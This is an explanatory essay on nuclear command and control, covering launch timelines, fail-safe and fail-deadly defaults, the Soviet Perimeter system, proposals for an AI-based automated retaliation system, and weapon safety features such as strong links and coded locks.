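# Fail-safe defaults in nuclear command, and the risk that automated systems misread a crisis

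## How a launch decision is made and where it can fail

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, people, procedures and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond, and sends or withholds a nuclear launch order. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states runs some version of it. The American version is the best documented, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems within it.

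Any such system can break, lose contact with the leadership or take in bad data, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it will do in those cases. Its default is what it does when no valid instruction arrives. In a fail-safe system, a fault, a lost connection or a doubtful input leaves the weapons unlaunched. In a fail-deadly system, the loss of leaders or communications leads towards retaliation, so that an enemy gains little by killing the leadership. Policy writers often use "fail-safe" more broadly. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) applies it to safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use in general.

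Having a "human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before a system can carry it out. Every known launch procedure already involves people at many points. In *The Finger on the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compared all nine nuclear-armed states and concluded that some steps may run automatically but that nothing about executing a launch order is automatic. This is only partly reassuring, because much depends on what information those people have and how many minutes they have to decide.

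### From sensor to weapon

The public record is fullest for one scenario, a Russian attack on the United States with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which take about 30 minutes to arrive. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) estimated a timeline for this scenario. Bruce Blair had served as a launch officer in an underground Minuteman missile centre in Montana and later studied command systems for decades.

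| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust plumes |
| 4 | Warning teams report their first level of confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | A Pentagon duty officer briefs the president on the threat and the options |
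| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The command centre formats and transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

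The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the warning stage into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Sensors report an event, and staff combine the reports with intelligence. Staff then check whether the data are valid, partly by calling the sensor sites, and a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. For North America, the head of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, makes that judgement. The system compares data from satellites, which detect heat, and radars, which detect reflected radio waves, so a condition that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other.

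It is unclear how far the launch process depends on confirmation by a second sensor. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, state that the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That is hard to reconcile with Blair's schedule, in which the president's briefing ends at about the time radars first detect anything. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, also puts radar detection at roughly ten minutes after launch, and warns that a president under pressure might decide before the ground systems report. The Department of Defense claims only that two sources help to clarify the situation. An assessment of a warning system should therefore establish whether a second sensor must confirm the threat before the process can continue, or only provides extra evidence that may come too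 late.

Officers normally bring more and more senior people into the conference until, if necessary, they add the president, according to Knight-Boyle, who interviewed a former head of US Strategic Command. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president at once. If the president wants to discuss strikes, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference", and the president can choose from a book of prepared options that a military aide carries in a briefcase called the "football". Advisers may be unreachable, but the president does not need their agreement, since neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Blair estimates that the president would have about six minutes to decide, while other estimates are somewhat under ten.

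To give an order, the president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This code proves the president's identity but does not launch missiles. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authenticating codes, which show that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, from enabling codes, which unlock missiles and warheads. The Pentagon command centre broadcasts both kinds in a message of about 150 characters. Land-based missiles are organised in squadrons of fifty, each with five two-officer crews. Every crew checks the message against codes in its own safe and turns its keys as a "vote", and two votes are enough to launch. Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm them in flight.

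The crews have almost no means of judging the order itself. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground capsule do not learn why the president issued it or whether an attack is in progress. They can confirm that the order is genuine, but it is up to the few people at the top of the chain to question the information behind it before the message goes out.

Missiles fired from a submarine close to the coast take only 10 to 15 minutes to arrive, while the sequence Blair describes needs about 20 minutes just to get an order to the crews. Blair concludes that such an attack could make it impossible to respond before impact, and that cruise missiles fired from nearby waters might arrive without any warning.

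Launch on warning means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before any has exploded; US officials usually call it "launch under attack". According to Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, the United States built the capability so that it could respond before an attack destroyed most of its forces, their command system and perhaps the president. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* stresses that no rule requires a president to use it. Critics reply that having the option makes a president more likely to use it. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces, on a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Defenders, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, answer that leaders would be unlikely to interpret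 ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both a prompt and a delayed option strengthens deterrence. The president is free to wait, but the briefings and the deadline create pressure to decide by about minute 17.

Outside this scenario, time pressure may hardly matter. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders could have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises. The command centre also has time to ask questions and summon advisers if a president is considering using nuclear weapons first.

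In Russia and France, as in the United States, the president decides whether to launch. India and Pakistan assign the decision to a council under the prime minister, which in principle means deliberation and a slower answer. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries regard such arrangements as less credible. Saltini and colleagues observe that India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which raises the worry that one failure there could disable the whole system.

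### The always/never demand

Every nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. The two requirements conflict because a check that can stop a false order can usually stop a genuine one too.

The voting rule for missile crews illustrates the trade-off between failing to carry out a valid order and launching without one. The probabilities below are illustrative; only the arrangement of five crews comes from the public record. Suppose each crew has a 10 per cent chance of failing to act on a valid order, because of damage or a broken link, and a 0.1 per cent chance of voting to launch without one. If one vote were enough, a valid order would fail only if all five crews failed, a chance of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, while the chance of a launch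 without an order would be about 1 in 200. If two votes were required, the chance of a launch without an order would fall to about 1 in 100,000, but the chance that a valid order fails would rise to about 1 in 2,200. Requiring all five votes would make a launch without an order practically impossible, but about two in five valid orders would fail.

This assumes that the crews err independently. A forged message with correct codes would reach all five at once, so counting their votes would add no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent checks fail together.

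Pre-delegation created the same conflict on a larger scale. Cold War planners feared that a Soviet strike would kill the president and leave nobody able to order a reply. Blair recounts that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan therefore gave senior commanders authority to launch in defined emergencies or, in Kennedy's case, left the existing authority in place. This made retaliation more certain and eased the pressure to fire on warning. It also spread the authorisation and unlock codes through the military, so a crew like Blair's could not have told a presidential order from a rogue one. President Clinton rolled back the delegation in about 1993, but the codes remained spread through the military. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, similarly concludes that when states give lower-level commanders the ability to fire early in a crisis, rather than later, they make the crisis more dangerous.

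Technical standards can also create pressure towards "always". Blair writes that US officials waive the requirement for bug-free command software to keep prompt launch available. "Always" is also much easier to measure than "never". *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a US Strategic Command instruction released under freedom of information law. The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit a weapon. For one radio link between command aircraft and missile silos, connectivity of 99 per cent is rated green and anything below 96 per cent is rated red. Staff can run such tests repeatedly, but there is no comparable series of trials for a launch that should never happen.

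Hayes objects that when planners calculate the chance that a weapon will reach its target, they assume the order was valid and properly issued. The resulting number accounts for hardware, enemy defences and flight path, but not the command system. Hayes fears that commanders, especially presidents, will trust this number more than they should.

### Three kinds of unwanted launch

An accidental launch results from a technical fault, without anyone intending to fire. An unauthorised launch is deliberate, but it is carried out by someone with no right to order it, such as a rogue officer or a network intruder. A mistaken launch begins with a valid order from the proper authority, who is acting on a false belief.

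Usage varies. A commentary in China-US Focus uses "inadvertent" for the first kind and includes careless or unprofessional conduct by personnel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, also refers to inadvertent use, and lists false warning of an attack among the dangers that a review of safeguards should address. Some incidents are hard to classify. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one, a human error that could have sent crews an order nobody had given. A leader who knowingly orders an unjustified strike fits none of the three descriptions, and that danger is part of the debate over whether one person should hold launch authority at all.

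Knight-Boyle judges that US protection against the first two kinds is strong, thanks to locks on the weapons, key turns that need several people, and authentication codes. Cyberattack may weaken that protection, though Blair considers an unauthorised launch by that route a remote possibility. These safeguards do not prevent a mistaken launch. In that case the president's card is genuine, the codes match, the crews vote to launch, and every component works as designed, but the president has received wrong information about what is happening.

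*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) divides the decision into four cases, since a warning is either real or false and the president either launches or does not. Two of these cases are errors. The president can hold fire during a real attack or launch irrevocably on a false warning. The paper argues that launch on warning makes both errors more likely, because the president has to choose before anyone can establish whether the warning is real. The second error is a practical risk because US warning systems have produced false alarms many times.

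Automated misreading threatens this part of the chain most. An operator who studies radar data can question whether a missile is really there, but an algorithm may report only whether an attack is in progress. Falcone and colleagues point out that because real attacks almost never happen, a system that reports "no attack" will almost always be right, and its operators will come to think it more accurate than it is. The result is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

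A misreading can also start outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, warns that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems can shape what leaders believe about a crisis without their knowing AI was involved. Requiring a human to approve every launch would not remove this risk, because that person would be relying on the same information.

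## Choosing what happens when no valid order arrives

Crews and machines also need a rule for when no valid order reaches them. An enemy may have killed the leadership, a cable may have failed, or the leaders may be alive and still arguing about doubtful data. Crews in a missile silo or submarine may be unable to tell these situations apart. A fail-safe default may tempt an enemy to destroy the leadership first. Under a fail-deadly default, a broken link can help start a war that nobody ordered.

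### Bombers, letters and delegated authority

In the late 1950s, US Strategic Air Command adopted a rule it first called "Fail Safe" and later "positive control". On warning of an attack, bombers could take off and fly to a set point outside Soviet territory. There the crews turned for home unless they had received a coded order to go on. If the radio failed, the signal was jammed or the president was dead, the bombers would not attack. Commanders could get vulnerable aircraft off the ground on weak evidence, because take-off did not commit them to an attack. But an enemy could also have turned the bombers back by cutting communications. Ballistic missiles cannot follow the rule, because nobody can recall them after launch.

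Each new British prime minister handwrites identical sealed letters to the commanders of the country's four ballistic missile submarines, and each boat keeps its letter in a safe. A commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and that nobody with authority remains in contact. Commanders reportedly check, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter may reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use their own judgement, or join an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so an enemy cannot count on restraint. A hidden submarine can stay at sea for weeks, which gives the commander time to make sure before opening the letter, but the prime minister had to write it without knowing who would attack or why.

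Delegation gives the choice to an officer who is alive to see what has happened. Under American arrangements that Clinton later rolled back, officers could launch if a Soviet first strike had destroyed the normal chain of command (The Washington Times, 2024). It is hard to say how far down the ranks such authority should go. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, asks whether it should reach a 50-year-old in Nebraska or a 35-year-old in West Germany. The trigger matters as much as the rank, because authority that passes to a commander only after confirmed nuclear explosions is much safer than authority that passes whenever communications fail.

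### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system named Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". A West Hawaii Today (2012) account of Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, calls it "partially automatic" and says its combat duty began in 1985. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a test on 13 November 1984. A missile took off from Kapustin Yar to transmit the launch order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo about forty minutes later.

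The system makes sense only as part of a wider Soviet procedure, which Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, has reconstructed from memoirs, interviews and some documents. Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. They expected enough missiles to survive an attack, and their radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough to give leaders time to decide. They planned to retaliate after the first explosions, which meant that the order might have to come from people whom the attack had already killed. In Podvig's reconstruction, the procedure ran as follows:

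1. The early-warning system raises an alarm and grades it, for example as a single target, a group or a massive launch. The General Staff's duty officer sets up a conference call that probably has to include the top political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command removes that block. It launches nothing.
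3. The same command authorises a reserve command post to order a launch later, under set conditions.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders who are still alive can then order retaliation or decline to.
5. If they are silent, the reserve post has to establish both that nuclear explosions have occurred and that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.
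6. The reserve post gives the order. Command missiles take off and transmit it directly to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

It is unknown how much freedom the people at the reserve post had between the last two steps. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that three duty officers were stationed there. According to HFUnderground's wiki page *Dead Hand System*, the system would shut down if links to the General Staff still worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack. If the links were dead, it would immediately pass launch authority to whoever was in the bunker. The wiki is weak evidence for this timer, which does not appear in Podvig's sequence.

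The main dispute is whether Perimeter could fire without a decision by anyone in the bunker. The American analyst John Hines asked several Soviet insiders about this after the Cold War. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains his interviews with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, and Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) also includes one with Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on strategic arms in the Communist Party's Central Committee.

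| Source | Was there an automatic trigger? | When would it have been active? |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Yes. Light, radioactivity and pressure would set it off, and nobody needed to push a button | Only in a crisis |
| Kataev, 1993 | Yes. Local sensors would launch each command missile | Only after leaders had unblocked it |
| Surikov, 1993 | His team designed one, but the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Akhromeev, rejected it | Never |
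| Podvig, 2025 | Officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but too few leaders supported it | Never |

Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the adviser who talked Akhromeev out of it was Korobushin, the same man who had described the trigger to Hines as a working system. All three conversations survive as notes. Podvig's conclusion rests partly on Soviet documents and agrees with the engineer who designed the device, so the better-supported view is that a person would still have had to assess the situation and give the order. The accounts agree that nothing would have fired by itself in peacetime, because leaders had to enable the system first. That is more useful to a designer than knowing whether a person would have given the final order. A RAND paper describes Dead Hand as allowing a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership", which readers could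 easily take to mean that the system is always armed.

Less is known about the system's current state. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* cites a Russian missile forces commander who said in 2011 that the system was on combat duty, and a former commander who said in 2018 that it had been improved. Some media reports claim that it now uses AI, but none of these accounts establishes how much a human still decides.

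Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could send the preliminary command and wait, knowing that retaliation would not depend on his survival. In notes published by Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, wrote that leaders could order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on their territory. Podvig infers that no Soviet false alarm could by itself have led to a launch. This inference may be too strong. Korobushin said that his main objective was a control system able to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, and that it left the leadership more than ten minutes to decide. Podvig accepts that a launch on warning was technically possible, though very risky. He also notes that since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable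 data on a missile launch among the grounds for nuclear use.

### The case for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a Dead Hand*, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States consider an automated response based on AI. They start from the fact that attack times have shrunk. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, ballistic missiles need half an hour or less, and a RAND engineer they quote estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. An enemy could also begin by crippling the command system with stealthy cruise missiles, which fly low and take roundabout routes. If that system fails before the president's order gets out, the surviving weapons may never receive it. An enemy who believed this could happen might gamble on killing American leaders.

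Their solution is for the president to choose responses before any attack. AI would then detect an attack, select the response that fitted and direct the forces. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would rely on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) described the design in more detail. A newly elected president would work through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the response chosen for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to one of the chosen responses and authorise the strike. The president would switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree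 on each assessment before the system passed the data on, and a human would be brought in if they disagreed.

Deciding in advance is attractive even to someone who dislikes the automatic mode. Presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises, and a first decision made in peacetime, with advisers in the room, is likely to be better than one made in six minutes on the telephone.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) traces a deeper argument for the automatic mode to the economist Thomas Schelling. Once the warheads have landed, retaliation saves nobody, so an enemy may doubt that a human would order it. A machine that retaliates whatever happens removes that doubt and gives the enemy less reason to test whether a leader would respond. The doubt is reasonable. General Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet General Staff planner, told Hines that in the end "you might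 not find the man who will press that button". He remembered a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked several times whether it was really only an exercise.

### Survivable forces and the cost of error

Critics have often agreed that the problem exists but rejected the proposed solution. A commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute, said the diagnosis might be correct but the prescription was wrong. It noted that senior officers were also sceptical, including Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained of a straw man and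 pointed out that AI was one of four options in the original article. The others were a stronger second strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence warning, and placing missiles close enough to an enemy to put it under the same time pressure. He is right about the options, but a system that detects an attack, picks a response and directs the forces does launch without any further human decision.

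A stronger second strike is also the main reply to the AI option. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes the standard point that missile submarines at sea are likely to survive a first strike and can inflict a heavy blow in return. Silo-based missiles are vulnerable, which creates the pressure to launch on warning. If enough weapons survive, leaders can wait to retaliate until nobody doubts that an attack has happened, and a small number may be enough. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners expected only about 15 per cent of their mobile launchers to survive, and still counted on those to destroy 80 targets in the United States. Danilevich thought that a surviving tenth of an arsenal would be enough to destroy a state.

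Lowther and McGiffin object that riding out an attack means accepting the deaths of many Americans. But prompt retaliation would not save most of them, since it cannot stop warheads already in flight and would at best destroy some enemy weapons not yet launched. Their argument about command is stronger. A surviving submarine is useless if nobody can order it to fire, and hiding the weapons does not protect the president. The British letters and the Soviet reserve post both address this problem while leaving a person to decide whether the attack is real.

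Removing that person makes any error more dangerous. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer and produced a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken it for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Requiring several algorithms to agree would not have helped if they had all read the same tape, a common-cause failure like the one described earlier for missile crews.

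Lowther and McGiffin maintain that their design gives AI no decision-making authority, because the president has already chosen the response. But the system would still have to judge whether an attack is under way, and a wrong judgment could lead to a mistaken launch. Johnson adds that once such a device is active, nobody may be able to stop it, and that a third party might set it off by feeding it false signals. A president could presumably switch the American version back to manual, but the system is meant for use when the president is dead. Another article in War on the Rocks warns that a state could also use an automated system to back offensive threats, so that an opponent who refused to give way would risk automatic war.

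### A threshold for launching

Much of this disagreement concerns how sure a decision-maker should be before launching, and a simple inequality makes the terms explicit. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let B be the extra loss from waiting if it is real, and C the loss from launching by mistake if it is not. The expected loss from waiting is pB, and the expected loss from launching at once is (1 − p)C. Launching at once is better only if

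pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C).

If C is 99 times B, p must exceed 0.99. That ratio is illustrative, like every other number in this calculation.

B covers only what delay adds, such as missiles destroyed in their silos, the chance that no order can get out afterwards, and any enemy weapons that a prompt strike would have destroyed on the ground. It excludes deaths from the first strike, because launching would not have prevented them. Survivable forces and a survivable chain of command reduce all but the last of these additions. Suppose that a mistaken launch does 900 units of harm, and that waiting does 100 if nothing survives to retaliate.

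| Share of the loss from waiting that survivable forces prevent | B | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.900 |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 0.947 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 0.989 |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 0.999 |

A leader could launch while accepting nearly a one-in-ten chance of being wrong at the top of the table, and about one in a thousand at the bottom. But if AI and better sensors let an enemy find submarines, B rises and the bar for launching falls, even though the warning data are no more reliable than before.

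The inequality ignores what a state can learn by waiting. A few more minutes of radar data, or the absence of any explosion, can move p close to 0 or 1. The inequality also treats launch as the only possible action. Sending bombers to a turn-back point or issuing a preliminary command has a much smaller C, so weaker evidence can justify it, although the other side may see those steps and become alarmed. Nobody can measure B or C precisely. The value of p depends on how well a state can test its warnings, and a threshold of 0.999 is of little practical use to a staff that cannot tell 0.99 from 0.999.

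The inequality's largest omission is deterrence. It applies only after a warning has arrived, while Lowther and McGiffin hope that a dead hand would prevent the attack in the first place. Suppose the system lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by d and raises the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by m. If the two kinds of war would be about equally bad, the system is worth having only if d is greater than m. For example, if the yearly chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 and a dead hand would halve it, the system would have to add less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year.

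Nobody knows either number. Where submarines already make retaliation likely, d is probably small, because few enemies are left to deter. A state with less warning time and fewer survivable weapons has more to gain, which may be why ChinaTalk introduces its discussion with the view that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but that target does not cover sensors that misread an event. Switching a system on only in a crisis concentrates its use in the weeks when forces on both sides are moving and false readings are hardest to dismiss. If the enemy has never heard of the system, d is zero. Soviet officials discussed announcing that an automatic mode was active, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so while the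 secret held, the system's value lay in reassuring Soviet leaders that they could wait.

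## Building the default into weapons and orders

A default of no launch works only if the hardware carries it out, even when a weapon is on fire, falling from an aircraft or stolen. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, therefore separates reliability, the probability that a weapon works when it should, from safety, which depends on how the weapon fails. For safety, designers prefer passive features that work without power or a human operator.

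Early American bombs were safe because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until they armed the weapon. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which left the factory fully assembled. The declassified studies in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that this change made weapons quicker to use but made safety depend on switches and procedures.

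### Goldsboro, 1961

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, traces what happened to the first bomb, using a once-classified 1987 review and an internal film from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' arming and firing systems:

1. The twisting bomb bay pulled out a safety pin. It had to move horizontally, so a simple fall would not have removed it, and normally the crew would have pulled it from the cockpit with a cord.
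2. With the pin gone, a generator powered the bomb as it left the aircraft.
3. Pressure switches responded to the descent, the parachute opened and a timer ran.
4. The batteries came on.
5. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal.

The signal did not set off the bomb because one more switch was still set to "safe". The crew controlled that switch from the cockpit with a 28-volt signal.

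The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. According to the National Security Archive, the impact turned its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts needed to carry the current. The 1987 review adds that the bomb's conventional explosive went off. Searchers never recovered one component, which contained highly enriched uranium.

Sandia's engineers concluded in 1961 that the switch on the first bomb had worked exactly as it should. Arms Control Wonk (2013) quotes a later Sandia reviewer, Parker Jones, who found that three of the four safety devices had failed and that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Both descriptions are accurate, but Jones's is more useful to a designer. The three devices were not independent, because each responded to some part of a bomb leaving an aircraft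 and falling, which is what happened when the B-52 broke up. The fourth, the switch, needed a signal that the crash did not supply. Even its success was partly luck, since Sandia's film mentions some thirty other incidents in which a switch of this type had operated inadvertently.

The military was already removing the cords that had helped pull the pins, and Sandia urged it to finish quickly on every bomb of that family assigned to airborne alert. The Air Force kept flying armed B-52s around the clock until another crashed in Greenland in January 1968.

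### Strong links and weak links

In a modern American warhead, a barrier surrounds the parts essential for detonation and keeps out electrical energy, including lightning. Firing energy can pass only through two switches called strong links. Each stays off until it receives its own pattern of long and short pulses, whereas the switch at Goldsboro needed only the right voltage. Designers choose the patterns so that no natural signal resembles them, and a wrong pattern locks the switch in the safe position.

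One pattern represents human intent, and the other represents a real flight. The weapon must not store the intent pattern, so a person has to enter it. For the flight pattern, sensors such as accelerometers check that the warhead has gone through the right sequence of conditions, which for a ballistic missile means leaving and re-entering the atmosphere. A lorry crash does not produce that sequence. But a bomb that falls from a broken aircraft goes through many of the same conditions as one dropped on purpose, so the flight signal cannot replace the human one.

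A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part the weapon needs to detonate. It fails at a lower temperature or a milder shock than the barrier and the strong links. Designers place it beside a strong link so that both are exposed to the same heat. By the time the strong link fails, the weapon can no longer work.

These features have drawbacks. A weapon that has been through a fire may be useless. The Department of Defense accepts this because it does not expect full reliability after an accident. Some warheads use ordinary explosive instead of a type that resists shock and heat, because the resistant type is heavier and bulkier.

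### What "one in a billion" can prove

The United States adopted numerical safety criteria in 1968. In the Department of Defense handbook's current wording, they cover the time before a weapon receives its enabling signals:

- In normal conditions, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
- In an accident, it must not exceed one in a million per credible accident.

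Under a related rule, if an accident sets off the conventional explosive at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

The National Security Archive gives the late-1960s standard in another form, as a yearly risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. The two versions fit together. If a weapon serves for ten years, which is an illustrative figure, the normal-conditions rule gives

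10,000 weapons × (1/1,000,000,000 per lifetime) ÷ 10 years = 1/1,000,000 per year.

The accident rule gives the same yearly risk if about one weapon a year suffers a severe accident.

No testing programme could confirm such numbers directly. If n independent trials produce no failures, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of failure is below about 3/n. Showing that the chance of a detonation in a crash is below one in a million would therefore take about three million crashes without one. Thirty accidents without a nuclear explosion would show only that the chance per accident was below about 10 per cent.

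Engineers instead test each part and multiply the failure probabilities. Suppose, again for illustration, that each strong link has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a certain kind of crash. If the two fail independently, both will fail in one such crash in a million. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that defeats both links, both will fail in about one crash in 100,000, which is ten times the limit. The calculation is accurate only if the failures are independent, and it would have been badly wrong for the first three devices at Goldsboro.

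Sandia ran into this problem in the mid-1970s. Its review of the stockpile could not predict when certain accidents would cause a nuclear detonation, or even show analytically how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials kept the weapons in service and ordered more studies because no accidental detonation had yet happened, which is weak evidence of safety by the 3/n rule. Sandia's staff objected and named four weapon types that needed urgent attention, and the Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979.

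The criteria are still useful because they require designers to list the accidents they considered and explain why they expect the barriers to fail independently. But the criteria do not apply once the enabling signals arrive, so they do not protect against stolen codes or a president acting on a false warning.

### Coded locks and the eight zeros

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. President Kennedy's administration ordered the locks in June 1962. In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004), who has studied their declassified history, writes that capture was the main worry. American weapons stood on allied territory, some close to the West German border. An ally might take one, an invading army might overrun a position, or a desperate junior officer might fire without permission.

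The lock sits inside the weapon's tamper-resistant shell. In a set of slides, Bellovin (2004) quotes a designer who thought bypassing the lock should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". The signals for human intent and flight guard well against accidents but less well against people, because they come from outside the shell and a thief might be able to imitate them.

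Minuteman missiles had a separate coded control, which regulated the missile rather than the warhead and was a safeguard against the launch crews themselves. Before it was introduced, the main technical check was that two officers had to turn keys several metres apart within seconds of each other. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) reports that launch officers worked out that one person could turn both keys with a spoon and a length of string.

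Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, said that this coded control was a formality for years. Blair (2015) maintains that before 1977 crews had to set a panel in the launch centre to eight zeros for the missiles to accept a launch command, and that every crew knew the code. When the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true, the Pentagon replied that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

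The two statements can hardly both be true. Blair had worked with the equipment and his account is specific, but the denial is equally definite. Bellovin finds the story believable because the Pentagon worried greatly that locks would block a valid launch, and senior generals resented an order they took as a sign of Kennedy's distrust. He also notes that Blair's original note confused the missile control with the permissive action link. Even if Blair is right, the story does not show that the warheads' own locks were set to zeros.

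A lock will pass any functional test even if everyone knows its code, because it still opens with the right code and stays shut with a wrong one. An auditor also has to ask who knows the code, who chose it and when it last changed.

### Orders that need several people

American missile, submarine and bomber crews cannot use their nuclear weapons without a code from outside the crew. Under the two-person rule, whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, at least two cleared people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step. The rule requires more staff and time, and work stops if only one qualified person is available.

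Two people in the same room may still collude, or one may overpower the other. The two-vote rule for Minuteman squadrons reduces this risk because the second crew sits in another capsule several miles away. Nobody in the first capsule can turn that crew's keys with a string or threaten them with a pistol.

Another limit, according to an article in War on the Rocks, is that American safeguards concentrate on the time before the president authorises any nuclear use. The article argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, just when leaders most need tight control.

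The voting system depends on communications, which failed at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming in October 2010. For most of an hour, launch crews lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, one-ninth of the land-based force. The squadron's five launch centres normally take turns to query the missiles. According to press reports at the time, one centre's computer transmitted out of turn and disrupted the exchanges of all five. The Air Force eventually blamed a badly installed circuit card.

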